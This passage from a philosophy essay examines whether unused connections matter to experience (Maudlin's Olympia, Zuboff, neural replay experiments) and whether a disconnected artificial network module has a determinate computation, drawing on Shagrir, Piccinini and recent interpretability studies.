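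This is very hard to believe, but direct evidence against it is difficult to find. Neurons produce a person's reports, so if the firing is identical, the reports will be too. Studies of anaesthesia offer some indirect support for Maudlin. The philosopher Colin Klein, who discusses Maudlin's argument in *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"*, also considers how inhaled anaesthetics work. This is still partly a mystery, since even xenon, a chemically inert gas, can abolish consciousness at high concentrations. Campero and colleagues report Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by disabling ones that would have stayed silent anyway. Nobody has found a drug that removes consciousness while leaving all neural activity unchanged, though we would have trouble recognising one if it existed.

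### Replaying a brain

If unused connections don't matter to present experience, perhaps no connections do, and the firing of the neurons is enough. *The Story of a Brain*, a 1981 short story by Arnold Zuboff, describes an extreme case. Scientists keep a dying man's brain in a bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. After an accident splits the brain in two, they consider joining the halves with wires, but the signals would arrive slightly late. Instead they attach a device to each half, programmed in advance to deliver the impulses the other half would have sent. Each half now fires as it would have in a whole brain, but neither affects the other.

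It then seems pointless to keep the halves in the same laboratory, or even to stimulate them on the same day. Over ten centuries the scientists' successors divide the brain until every neuron has its own bath and its own attendant. At each stage a few doubters suggest that something essential has been lost, and the others ask how the neurons could detect the loss. Finally, an attendant realizes that if position, connection and timing are all irrelevant, firing one neuron of each type once would be enough for every possible experience, and such firings happen in everybody's head all the time. But then the attendants' own experiences might depend on nothing more than such firings, and they would have no reason to believe the physiology on which they based the project.

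Maudlin points out that his opponents can answer Zuboff. In a normal brain, it may be true that neuron B wouldn't have fired if neuron A hadn't. This is no longer true once a programmed device drives B, so the scattered neurons don't carry out the original computation. Zuboff's case is therefore a reason to think that experience requires more than a pattern of firing. Maudlin thinks Olympia shows that adding the right conditionals isn't enough, and that the parts must also actually affect one another.

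*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) updates Zuboff's story with techniques neuroscientists already use on single cells. In the thought experiment, a participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while researchers record every action potential (the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals) in her brain. They then play the recording back into the same neurons with a voltage clamp, an electrode system that holds a cell at whatever voltage the experimenter chooses and overrides all other influences on it. The experiment has three steps, and at each one Gidon, Aru and Larkum ask whether she still sees green.

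| Step | What the researchers do | Who would say that the experience ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replay the recording with all synapses intact | Supporters of integrated information theory, because the neurons no longer determine one another's firing |
| 2 | Use light to block every synapse in the brain, and replay the recording | Someone who thinks that chemical events at the synapse are essential |
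| 3 | Cut out the visual cortex, and replay the recording in both parts | Supporters of theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, which the surgery could disrupt |

The neurons fire in the same pattern every time, and she always presses the button because the replay also drives her motor neurons. Gidon and colleagues argue that someone who accepts that she sees green in step 1 has little reason to change their mind later, since the clamp has already made the synapses irrelevant to the firing. Further cuts would then leave a conscious brain whose neurons are scattered like those in Zuboff's story. They think several theories imply this result unless their supporters add an assumption, including global workspace theory and Francis Crick and Christof Koch's theory, which links consciousness to the firing of particular neurons.

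A functionalist may not have to add anything. If broadcasting means that activity in one region causes activity in many others, there is no broadcasting during the replay, even though each region does what it would have done in response to a broadcast. Gidon and colleagues reply to such arguments by asking why the brain should be special, since a heart would still pump blood if the activity of every cell were replayed and the cells no longer triggered one another. But a heart pumps if it moves blood, however its cells are coordinated, whereas a functionalist thinks that an experience consists in certain causal relations, which the replay removes.

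In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), Gidon and colleagues also simulated the replay in a simplified artificial brain, with a light sensor, two input nodes and a model of the visual cortex. The simulation makes it easy to see what the replay preserves and removes, but it does not show whether the replay produces an experience of seeing green.

Gidon and colleagues deny that the replayed brain is an island of awareness, because a real light caused the recorded activity and the replay makes the participant press a real button. But one could record a dream in a brain with no working nerves and replay that. There would then be no stimulus or button press, and the only question would be whether the neurons have to cause one another's firing for there to be experience.

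The experiment becomes a neural Olympia if the controller also monitors the signals that reach each neuron through its synapses, and switches off all the clamps as soon as those signals differ from the recording. The brain would then respond to any change just as it did originally, but if nothing changed, the controller would drive every neuron from start to finish. We can't use Step 1 alone to learn whether unused connections matter, because the synapses would have no effect even if things went differently. In the neural Olympia they would, so someone who thinks that the right conditionals are enough has to say that the addition could restore the experience.

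### Replies to Maudlin

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that Olympia doesn't perform the computation Maudlin's argument requires. According to Barnes, a system computes something from an input only if the input is an active cause of what the system does. Klara drains a trough because the trough is full, but Olympia's arm would have opened the same drain whether or not the trough was full, so the water doesn't cause it to act. If this is right, claim 1 doesn't apply to Olympia, and a computational theory of consciousness can still be true.

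Much depends on what counts as "active". When the arm releases a latch above a full trough, the water holds up the float. Without the water, the float would drop and a spare copy of Klara would take over. The water prevents something that would have stopped the arm, and we often count such prevention as a kind of causation. A pillar helps explain why a roof is still up, although nothing moves. Barnes needs a stricter notion of cause, but one that is too strict would exclude much of what happens in brains, where neurons often fire because others have stopped inhibiting them.

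Barnes's condition also needs adjusting before it can apply to islands, which have no sensory input. The troughs are Klara's memory as well as its input, so the natural extension is to require that a system's earlier states actively cause its later ones. An isolated, dreaming brain could meet this condition, but the brain in the replay experiment could not.

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, starts from the mismatch Maudlin noticed. Consciousness seems to depend on activity, whereas computation seems to depend on structure, including inactive structure. Klein proposes basing computation on the dispositions of the material that carries it out. On this view, a system is actively computing only because of changes in the intrinsic properties of that material. Extra structure that would become active only under other circumstances isn't part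 of the computation, so experience doesn't have to depend on it.

Something can keep a disposition even when the corresponding simple conditional is false. A fragile glass wrapped in packing is still fragile, though it wouldn't break if struck. The metal between the gears is like the packing, because it changes what Olympia would do but doesn't change any moving part. A defender of Klein's view can therefore say that neither the metal nor the rust affects what happens in Olympia during the run.

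Klein doesn't deny that Olympia computes, but in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* he argues that a machine that merely reproduces a fixed series of changes belongs with Alan Turing's O-machines, even if it would have behaved like an ordinary Turing machine in other circumstances. An O-machine is a Turing machine with an "oracle", which supplies certain answers in a single step without working them out. To tell which kind a machine is, Klein asks where someone could intervene on its basic operations. In Klara, we could intervene on each operation that leads from reading a trough to changing it. Olympia's arm lacks those operations, so we could intervene only on the finished series. On this view, Olympia and Klara have different architectures, and someone who ties experience to Klara's architecture needn't say that Olympia has a toothache.

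Valerie Hardcastle gave a related reply in *Conscious Computations* (1993). She accused Maudlin of confusing an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. The algorithm specifies what should happen on every tape, but a computation is a particular change from an input to an output.

Kanai and Ma turn the idea into a condition on what counts as a system's organisation. Their definition includes facts about how the system would respond to interventions, but only if the parts that would produce the response are "load-bearing", meaning they also help to produce the system's present state. In their looped device, each register passes its value on at every step, so the register that would respond to an intervention already helps to produce the present state. Disconnected backup machinery doesn't meet the condition. They give Olympia's arm as an example of an idle part, which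 is somewhat confusing because the arm is what moves. Their point applies to the spare copies of Klara.

The condition gives the right result for Olympia, but it's not clear that, as they claim, it follows from the rest of their theory. They say an idle part fails their requirement that interventions have systematic effects. Yet if someone poured water into an empty trough, the float would rise and the correct copy of Klara would start up, which looks like a systematic effect. It seems better to treat the condition as a separate assumption, motivated by Maudlin's argument.

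All these replies save computational theories by giving up the idea that a machine's full table of conditionals is enough to make it conscious. Maudlin ends close to this position, allowing that computational structure may be necessary for consciousness, provided that the system's activity directly supports the conditionals.

### Bishop's argument against machine consciousness

Mark Bishop draws a stronger conclusion in "Counterfactuals Cannot Count" (2002), a reply to Chalmers. He considers a robot that is supposed to have experiences because of its program. If we know exactly what input the robot will receive over some period, we can tell which branch the program will take at each branching point. Bishop imagines a series of robots, each with one more unused branch removed, until the last robot can only go through a fixed sequence of states. All of them behave in the same way throughout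 the period.

If removing a branch that the robot never enters can't affect its experience, the last robot feels whatever the first one did. But the last robot no longer responds to anything. It only runs through a fixed sequence of states, and Putnam's method lets us find such a sequence in any rock. So if the program makes the first robot conscious, there are experiences almost everywhere. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program is not enough to make a machine conscious. He later used the argument in "Why Computers Can't Feel Pain" (2009).

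There are two ways to remove a branch, and neither gives Bishop everything he needs. Suppose a robot's instruction is "if the sensor reads hot, move the arm; otherwise, keep still". We could replace it with "move the arm". But the original robot checks its sensor and the new one doesn't, so they go through different physical processes and could differ in experience without violating Maudlin's claim 3. Alternatively, we could keep the check and delete only what follows "otherwise". The process is then the same when the sensor reads hot, but the robot would have no instruction to follow if the reading were cold. It is therefore still sensitive to its sensor, and a series of such deletions doesn't end with anything like a rock.

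Bishop could fairly reply that a single check is too small to make the difference between pain and no experience. But removing all the checks removes much of the robot's causal activity. His argument works well against the view that a list of states is enough for experience, but neither it nor Maudlin's rules out experience in a machine whose active parts affect one another in the right way.

### Cutting a silent nerve

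We can apply the argument to isolation. Imagine a woman lying still and dreaming of a tune. For the next minute, one of her motor nerves will carry no signals in either direction. A surgeon cuts it at the start of that minute, and throughout the minute her brain goes through exactly the states it would have gone through without the cut. Does the cut change her dream?

If an unused connection can matter to present experience, cutting a dreaming woman's unused nerves might make her dream fade or stop, even though every neuron in her brain behaved the same and she would describe the same dream on waking. Functionalists who think consciousness requires working inputs and outputs must accept that this would happen once a surgeon had cut enough nerves. So must functionalists who require only a capacity to respond, if they think cutting the nerves removes that capacity.

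If an unused connection can't matter to present experience, cutting it doesn't change her dream. But then an isolated brain's ability to respond if reconnected can't be part of what makes it conscious now. It would be odd for a nerve that doesn't exist to contribute to experience when an intact but idle one doesn't.

A functionalist therefore can't use the possibility of reconnection to explain why an isolated brain is conscious unless she also accepts that cutting a silent nerve could change experience. But if reconnecting a brain would make someone wince, that is still evidence about the brain's present state, just as whether a car would start is evidence about its engine. The possibility of reconnection might also help us decide what to call an experience that exists for other reasons, and it may matter more for beliefs than for experiences. Maudlin accepts that intelligence and understanding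 seem more like dispositions than a toothache does, though he thinks his argument threatens computational theories of them too. It would be strange to say that Olympia solved a problem intelligently only if no one had slid the metal between its gears.

If unused connections don't matter to present experience, there is an argument that islands of awareness are possible. Suppose that for one minute no signals passed between the dreamer's brain and the rest of her nervous system. Cutting every connection at the start of that minute wouldn't change anything that happened in her brain, so by Maudlin's claim 3 she would go on dreaming, and for that minute she would be an island. In real life, signals from the body never stop completely, and a severed brain might soon enter other states. But if such a minute is possible, so is an island of awareness, and a functionalist who accepts claim 3 can't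 include inputs and outputs in a definition of experience.

### Inside and outside

A functionalist might try to avoid the choice by treating connections inside the brain differently from connections to the outside. The silent synapses would then matter to the dream, because they are part of the dreaming system, but the silent nerve would not. She could then keep Chalmers's conditionals about neurons and drop the ones about limbs.

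The skull is not a good basis for her distinction. The fibres between the hemispheres, which surgeons cut in a hemispherotomy, are inside the brain but outside either hemisphere. Some cells are partly inside the brain and partly outside it. The neurons that move the face, for example, have their cell bodies in the pons and send their fibres out to the muscles, so cutting the nerve outside the brainstem damages them. And as Zuboff's scientists noticed, we could replace any connection within the brain with a long wire that runs outside it.

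She could instead say that two neurons belong to the same system if each affects the other, perhaps through several steps. A nerve that only carries commands out to a muscle would then fall outside the system, unless we count loops that run through the body and the world. Integrated information theory draws roughly this kind of boundary. It also counts inactive elements, as Campero and colleagues note, so on this theory cutting a silent synapse inside the system can change an experience even if no neuron fires differently. The boundary is principled, but it doesn't answer Maudlin. Someone who adopts it has to reject claim 3 for connections inside the system and explain why a synapse that does nothing should matter because it belongs to a loop.

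The replies of Barnes, Klein, and Kanai and Ma suggest that only connections in use matter to present experience, wherever those connections are. On this view, the synapses through which neurons are sustaining the dream contribute to it, but the silent synapse and the silent nerve do not. This fits the evidence from anaesthesia and explains why one might deny that the replayed brain sees green. An isolated brain could be conscious because its parts are affecting one another now, regardless of what would happen if someone gave it a body.

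It isn't always obvious, though, which connections affect a system's present state. Take the two switches, A and B, that suppress each other. While A is on and B is off, A sends a signal that keeps B off, and B sends nothing. If we cut the wire from B to A, A still receives nothing and stays on, so the pair behaves exactly as before. By the test of the silent synapse, the wire had no effect. But without it B can no longer suppress A, and the pair can't store a bit. A functionalist who discards every connection that could be cut without immediate effect will discard half of this circuit, and perhaps many of the connections that gave the brain's states their roles. To keep the wire, a functionalist has to say that the absence of a signal can be a cause. This is plausible here, because A stays on only while B sends no signal, but a nerve that carries no pain signal might then contribute to a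 dreamer's comfort in the same way.

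## Which computation a disconnected artificial module performs

Even if only the connections in use matter to present experience, a functionalist who ties experience to computation has to say what the system is using them to compute. This is easier to study in artificial systems than in brains, because an engineer can disconnect a module completely and inspect its every connection and state. If she still can't say what the module computes, a lack of data isn't the reason.

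### When is an artificial module isolated?

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and sends out a number that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network does what its designers want.

When the network isn't running, its weights are a file. Nothing enters or leaves the file, but it is a poor candidate for an island of awareness because nothing happens in it beyond each memory cell holding its value. If someone loaded the file and ran it, the network would respond to a picture of a cat, but the computer would supply all the activity. Similarly, someone who built an animal around a single neuron would supply nearly everything that made the animal wince.

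A recurrent network is a better candidate because its units' present state helps determine their next one. Engineers could delete the layer that turns pictures into numbers and the layer that turns numbers into commands, and leave the core running. Its units would go on affecting one another, as the neurons of a disconnected hemisphere do. A severed nerve carries no signal, but the rule for updating the core may include a term for the input, and that term must still be given a value. The obvious choice is zero, which in many image networks also stands for a black pixel. If the input layer adds no constant of its own, the core passes through the same states whether that layer is missing or is delivering a picture of a completely dark room. A theory that considers only the core therefore can't distinguish seeing darkness from not seeing at all.

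Language models are harder to classify. A language model takes in a text and calculates how likely each word is to come next. A program then picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. If nobody types anything more, the model continues from its own earlier output. Whether it is then isolated depends on where we draw its boundary. The network alone has an input and an output at every step. If we count the text as part of the system, nothing enters except perhaps the random numbers that the program uses to choose between words, and nothing leaves unless somebody looks at the screen. Block raised a similar question about Turing machines, since he thought a person's tape would have to include the environment.

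Kanai and Ma define states by their effects on outputs, so which states the system has also depends on where its boundary is drawn. If the boundary surrounds the network alone, the network has a single state between steps, because it carries nothing over from one word to the next except stored results that save time. If the boundary also includes the text, any two texts that could lead to different continuations are different states. The larger boundary seems better here, because the process stops if the network is cut off from the text but continues if the two together are cut off from everything else.

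However, someone usually writes the opening of the text, and the network processes those words again at every later step. They resemble a memory because the writer may have left long ago, but the network still processes them as it did when they arrived. Sensory input must not shape an island's experiences, so the clearest example is a model that starts from an empty text.

### One gate, two computations

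Computers do logic and arithmetic with gates, small circuits that turn input voltages into an output voltage. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, discusses Sprevak's example of a gate that gives a high voltage if both its inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. Engineers usually let high stand for 1 and low for 0. The gate then computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. But they could let high stand for 0 and low for 1, and the same gate would then compute OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

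| Input voltages | Output voltage | AND (high is 1) | OR (high is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

No measurement of the gate can show which of the two functions it computes, because both descriptions predict the same voltages. This is an example of computational indeterminacy, in which one physical process fits several computations equally well.

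Agreeing on a notation in which a higher voltage never stands for a lower digit doesn't always remove the problem. It remains in a device that Shagrir describes in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, which distinguishes high (7 to 10 volts), medium (4 to 6) and low (0 to 3) voltages. The device outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case.

| | Input 2 high | Input 2 medium | Input 2 low |
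|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1 high** | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Input 1 medium** | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Input 1 low** | Medium | Medium | Low |

If only high counts as 1, and medium and low both count as 0, the device computes AND. If high and medium both count as 1, it computes OR. These two descriptions group the voltages differently, whereas the two descriptions of the simple gate grouped them the same way and differed only in which voltage counted as 1. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* argues that philosophers have conflated the problem of how to group a system's physical states with the problem of how to interpret the groups.

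Both descriptions group neighbouring voltages and hold for every possible input, so neither relies on a trick like Putnam's with the rock. Shagrir also describes a device whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and medium otherwise. It computes AND whether we group medium voltages with low or with high. But when both inputs are medium, this counts as two 0s giving 0 under the first grouping and two 1s giving 1 under the second.

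Larger circuits can have the same ambiguity. Shagrir combines his three-voltage device with a similar one to get a circuit that adds two binary digits under one grouping but is a pair of OR gates under the other. He argues that one could build circuits with any number of gates this way. He doesn't claim that ordinary chips are like this, and he says such circuits might be costly and inefficient, but no law of nature prevents someone from building them.

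### Meaning, use and voltage

Shagrir thinks that implementing an automaton is a purely physical matter, but that which computation a device performs depends on what its states represent. The three-voltage device implements both AND and OR, whatever its states represent. To adapt his example, suppose that the device is part of a sensor whose low and medium outputs both represent apples, while its high output represents oranges. The sensor then computes AND. If someone moves it to surroundings where its medium output also represents oranges, it computes OR, although nothing inside it has changed. Not every change of meaning changes the computation. If the outputs came to represent green and red things, with low and medium still representing the same colour, the sensor would still compute AND.

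This account also implies that a system whose states represent nothing doesn't compute. Michael Rescorla has objected that Block's drinks machine goes through its table of states even though none of them has a meaning. Shagrir agrees that the states have no meaning, but says that the machine only implements an automaton and computes nothing. If implementing an automaton were enough for computing, he argues, stomachs and hurricanes would compute too.

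Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, argues that a system's computation is fixed by its functional properties, which we can describe without mentioning meaning. He agrees with Shagrir that we may have to look outside a device to tell which of its computations matters. But he thinks it is enough to look at what the device does for the larger mechanism it belongs to, such as a computer with a keyboard and display or an animal with sense organs and muscles. For example, if the three-voltage device controls an arm that moves only when the output is high, medium and low have the same effect, so the device computes AND.

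Shagrir replies that the arm might move a lot when the output is high, a little when it is medium and not at all when it is low. We would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement, which repeats the original problem. Considering effects beyond the arm's movement may not help if, for example, large movements reach large apples and small movements reach small ones. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* also finds that Piccinini's approach fails for the three-voltage device, and proposes that a system's most proximal function should determine which computation it performs.

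Shagrir's reply works only if the difference between medium and the other voltages is preserved at every stage. Machines often erase such differences. For example, a switch that closes at 7 volts responds the same way to medium and low voltages, and so does everything after it. In many real machines, how the voltages are used may therefore determine which computation a module performs, even if someone could build a machine in which it doesn't.

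The meaning of a device's outputs and the way they are used could also support different descriptions of what it computes. Suppose that high and medium outputs both represent oranges, but the arm moves only when the output is high. Shagrir argues that to explain how the device sorts oranges from apples, we have to describe it as computing OR, although AND would explain the movement of the arm. Piccinini objects that many philosophers and scientists hope to explain how mental states get their meaning partly in terms of computation, and that this explanation would be circular if computation already depended on meaning. Shagrir replies that the meanings might have a non-semantic explanation, though it couldn't rely on the computation.

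Dewhurst identifies a computation without appealing to meaning or to the system's surroundings. He says that describing the voltages fully describes the computation. We can't tell from the voltages whether the simple gate is AND or OR, but we can distinguish it from its mirror image, a gate that gives a low voltage only if both inputs are low. Dewhurst concludes that whether something is an AND gate isn't a computational question. In his view, a physical system's computational structure doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it, but its logical function does.

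But if the voltages define the computation, two gates that use different voltages can't compute the same thing, and neither can an electronic gate and a hydraulic one. That would be an odd result for a functionalist, who wants mental states not to depend on what they are made of. Dewhurst admits that, taken to its extreme, his view might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent. He suggests either letting experts decide which physical differences matter or accepting the conclusion.

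Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposes a less demanding version, in which computation depends only on the pattern of relations. For the three-voltage device, this pattern is the table above with "high", "medium" and "low" replaced by arbitrary letters. A system of water pipes with three levels of pressure could then perform the same computation. Shagrir still objects that, on this version, a device with three levels could never be equivalent to one with two, even if people used both as AND gates for the same job. If a factory made thousands of sensors that all worked by computing AND, and someone discovered that a few also responded to a third voltage, Shagrir thinks we would go on classifying all the sensors together. Coelho Mollo accepts that they should be classified separately, because a device with three levels can do more.

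Replacing voltages with letters also brings back the ambiguity of the simple gate. Both that gate and its mirror image fit the rule "give A if both inputs are A, and otherwise give B", with A as high in one case and low in the other. Doherty argues in *Computational Individuation* that the ambiguity arises because 0 and 1 have the same structure, so a theory that mentions only structure implies that there is only one binary digit. That would be absurd, but two things can play the same role and still be distinct. For example, −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and swapping them throughout algebra leaves every equation true. *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* argues that a solution based on David Hilbert's work to the corresponding problem in mathematics also works for computation. If so, structure can determine that a gate has two different states, even though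 it doesn't determine which is 0.

These accounts disagree about what the three-voltage device computes once it is disconnected. According to Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo, its computation stays the same because its voltages and the relations between them do. On Piccinini's account, the device loses the surroundings that determined which computation it performed, although he could appeal to what its designers built it to do. On Shagrir's account, the answer depends on what gives the device's states their meaning. If training gives them meaning, as it can give them a function, the meaning survives. If meaning requires present links with apples and oranges, the disconnected device still implements both AND and OR, but there is no longer any reason to say that it computes one rather than the other.

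### A network without its ends

The same problems arise in neural networks. Many networks calculate a unit's output with the function tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Reversing the sign of the number that goes in reverses the sign of the number that comes out:

tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*)

In a layer of three such units, reversing the signs of all the weights leading into one unit, and of any constant added there, reverses the sign of its output. If we also reverse the signs of the weights leading out of it, the next layer's input is unchanged. We can choose whether to do this for each unit, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities, and we can arrange the units, along with their weights, in 3! = 6 orders. Therefore, 8 × 6 = 48 settings of the weights give the same outputs for every input. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that there are no others if the network has only one such layer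 and no redundant units.

The same is true of a recurrent core with three units. Let *h* be the list of the units' present values, *x* the input and *y* the output. At each step:

*h*′ = tanh(*Wh* + *Ux* + *b*) and *y* = *Vh*

*W* contains the weights within the core, *U* the weights from the input, *V* the weights to the output, and *b* the constants. Let *P* be any of the 48 ways of reordering the units and reversing some of their signs. If we replace *W* with *PWP*⁻¹, *U* with *PU*, *b* with *Pb* and *V* with *VP*⁻¹, and start the new core in the corresponding state, it will be in state *Ph* whenever the old core would be in state *h*, so the two cores will always give the same output.

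While the input and output layers are attached, we can match the units of two such cores by their responses to inputs. For example, a unit in one core might become strongly positive when a picture contains a dog, while a different unit in the other core becomes strongly negative. Once the layers are gone, only *W* and *b* are left, but we can still check whether any of the 48 changes turns one core into the other. If exactly one does, we know which units correspond. If several do, the core has a symmetry, like the two switches that suppressed each other, and we can't tell from the dynamics which match is right. Even a unique match shows only that two states have the same role, not that either has anything to do with dogs.

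A core with a single unit illustrates what an engineer can and can't recover. Suppose that its rule is:

*h*′ = tanh(2*h* + 0.2)

The unit's value settles near 0.97 if it starts above about −0.20, and near −0.93 if it starts below that. These two stable values are called attractors. Suppose the unit comes from a network that classifies film reviews, and 0.97 means a review is favourable. After removing the other layers, the engineer can still predict every step and find both attractors. She can also tell them apart, because more starting values lead to one than to the other. But she can't tell that 0.97 meant "favourable", because a network that used 0.97 for unfavourable reviews could have had exactly the same core with different layers around it.

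She can also find out which differences matter to later parts of the core. Suppose the core contains Shagrir's device, followed by the switch that closes at 7 volts. The switch responds the same way to medium and low, so we have a reason to group them that doesn't depend on anything outside the core. But if the switch was in the output layer, that reason disappears when the engineer removes the layer.

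Shagrir and the philosopher Frances Egan have discussed a similar point. Egan holds that the content of a computational state is only a "gloss" on its causal role. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir says that she has yet to explain cases of indeterminacy. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that a device's causal organisation determines how it reacts to its inputs, and that any outside facts which affect its reactions are also causal facts, not facts about what represents what. Her reply supports using the switch to group voltages, but it doesn't settle which group is 0 and which is 1. Egan might say that this belongs to the gloss.

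### Searching for a network's algorithm

Researchers who study how neural networks work usually look beyond the rule for each unit for a simpler algorithm that explains what the whole network does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two inner layers of three units each, so they could check every part of it.

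They first looked for circuits, smaller networks inside the larger one that do the same job, and tested each one by running it alone. They found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for each in the network. They found both, with 159 perfect matches in total. In a perfect match, changing an internal variable of the algorithm always had the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding units. None of the counts includes explanations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, so the ambiguity between AND and OR doesn't explain why the numbers are so large.

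Larger networks had even more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the inner layers widened from two units to five. No network had exactly one interpretation, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

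These results are partly due to lenient criteria. A circuit leaves out much of the network, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter test would require an explanation to cover all of the network's states or give a causal reason for omitting some. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since a true explanation could easily involve one more unit than a false one.

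*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, a more demanding way of matching a network to an algorithm. One of its tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". An algorithm could find it by working out the order of the names, storing that order as a variable, and using it to choose a name. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on one sentence and record part of its internal state. They then run it on another sentence and replace the same part with the recorded one. If that part holds the variable, the network's answer should change as the algorithm's would if its variable were replaced in the same way.

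The researchers also need an alignment map, a rule for finding the variable in the network's state. Most studies allow only linear maps, which here means rotating or reflecting the state before replacing part of it. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. Sutter and colleagues proved that without it, under five assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for the same task. The most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can still produce every possible output, and that the network gets the task right.

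The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. So they also trained maps and tested them on new examples. In the task about names, complicated maps achieved a perfect match even with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. With the largest model, which had 410 million weights, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained.

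A model with random weights hasn't learned to track the order of the names, but it preserves enough information about the sentence for a complicated map to work out the order and put the result where it will produce the right answer. The map therefore performs the computation that the algorithm was supposed to explain. Putnam could fit every automaton to a rock because he placed no limit on how to group the rock's states, and placing no limit on the maps causes the same problem here. Allowing only linear maps avoids this but assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always do so.

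These tests all rely on inputs and outputs. Sutter and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to share both, and they judge a match by the network's answers. Even these requirements don't identify the algorithm, and a detached core can't meet them because it gives no answers. An engineer could use the core's later states instead, as Kanai and Ma do when they include internal readouts in their definition of a system's organisation. But she would then have to decide how those states correspond to the algorithm's results, which would give her even more freedom to find a match.

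The engineer still knows exactly how each unit in the core affects the others, and only the simpler description of the core is uncertain. That uncertainty hardly matters for a view like Chalmers's, which ties experience to a fine-grained organisation that the engineer could read directly from the weights. It is a bigger problem for views that tie experience to a workspace that broadcasts information, because the engineer first has to decide which parts of the core count as the workspace.

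If consciousness depends on the method a system uses, and not just on its inputs and outputs, a disconnected module might still use the method that consciousness requires. But Campero and colleagues note that philosophers still disagree about when two physical processes follow the same method.

### Does experience depend on the choice?

If experience depends on what a system computes, and what it computes depends on its surroundings, then an engineer could change a module's experience by unplugging it, or by attaching an arm that responds to different voltages, even if the module went through exactly the same states. Some philosophers would accept this for the content of an experience, as Dretske did when he held that experience depends on history. It is harder to accept that a module could start or stop having experiences in this way.

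The three-voltage device makes the problem worse. If it is part of a conscious machine and for one minute receives only two high voltages or two low ones, it never produces a medium voltage during that minute. AND and OR both give 1 for two 1s and 0 for two 0s, so whether the device is computing AND or OR depends entirely on how the rest of the machine would treat a medium voltage. If unused connections can't affect present experience, as Maudlin argued, this unused response can't affect it either.

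The alternative is that experience depends only on narrow structure, the relations among a system's own states. Disconnecting a module then makes no difference to experience, so long as the module's activity continues as before. But this kind of theory can't explain consciousness by the presence of AND gates rather than OR gates, or by any other difference that disappears when we swap labels.

Losing the difference between AND and OR seems harmless, because nobody thinks conjunction has a special feeling, but losing the difference between pleasure and pain would matter more. Designers often train a system with positive numbers for reward and negative ones for penalty. If a core contained mirror-image states for reward and penalty, a narrow theory would have to treat them alike, just like the damage and warmth states of the two switches. But if one state led the core to continue with a plan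 and the other to abandon it, they would have different roles even with no body to carry the plan out. A core that only stores the last signal it received may lack any such difference.

Shagrir points out that a functionalist could instead say that a system is conscious because it implements the right automaton, whatever it computes. His theory makes computation depend on meaning, but he regards implementation as purely physical, so on this view unplugging a module wouldn't change its experience. However, the module might implement several of the right automata at once, and the functionalist would then have to say, as Chalmers does, that it could have more than one mind.

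Researchers already assess artificial systems using lists of features that theories of consciousness associate with experience. The best-known list, published by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues in 2023, contains fourteen indicators drawn from several theories. It assumes for the sake of argument that the right computation is enough for consciousness. More than half of the indicators mention perception, input processing, agency or a body. A detached core would lack most of those indicators, or at least it would be unclear whether it had them. It could still have a model of its own attention, and a limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts to its other parts if those parts were detached with it.

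A low score wouldn't show that the core was unconscious, because the indicators are only evidence and no single one is necessary. But the score would be hard to interpret. Suppose a network had most of the indicators before an engineer removed its outer layers, and few of them afterwards. Judged by the list, it would now be less likely to be conscious, even if the core went through the same states both times. Someone who ties experience to narrow structure would have to disregard that drop in the score.

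The indicators also depend on what a system's states represent. Campero and colleagues list, as one challenge to digital consciousness, the view that a conscious representation requires something downstream to interpret it. In a detached core, only the core's own later states could do this. That might be enough for some representations. A state that represents the core's own attention is still connected to what it represents, whereas a state that represented dogs has lost its connection to them. Without attaching a camera or an arm, an engineer could change where the core directs its attention and check whether the state changes too and whether the rest of the core uses it.
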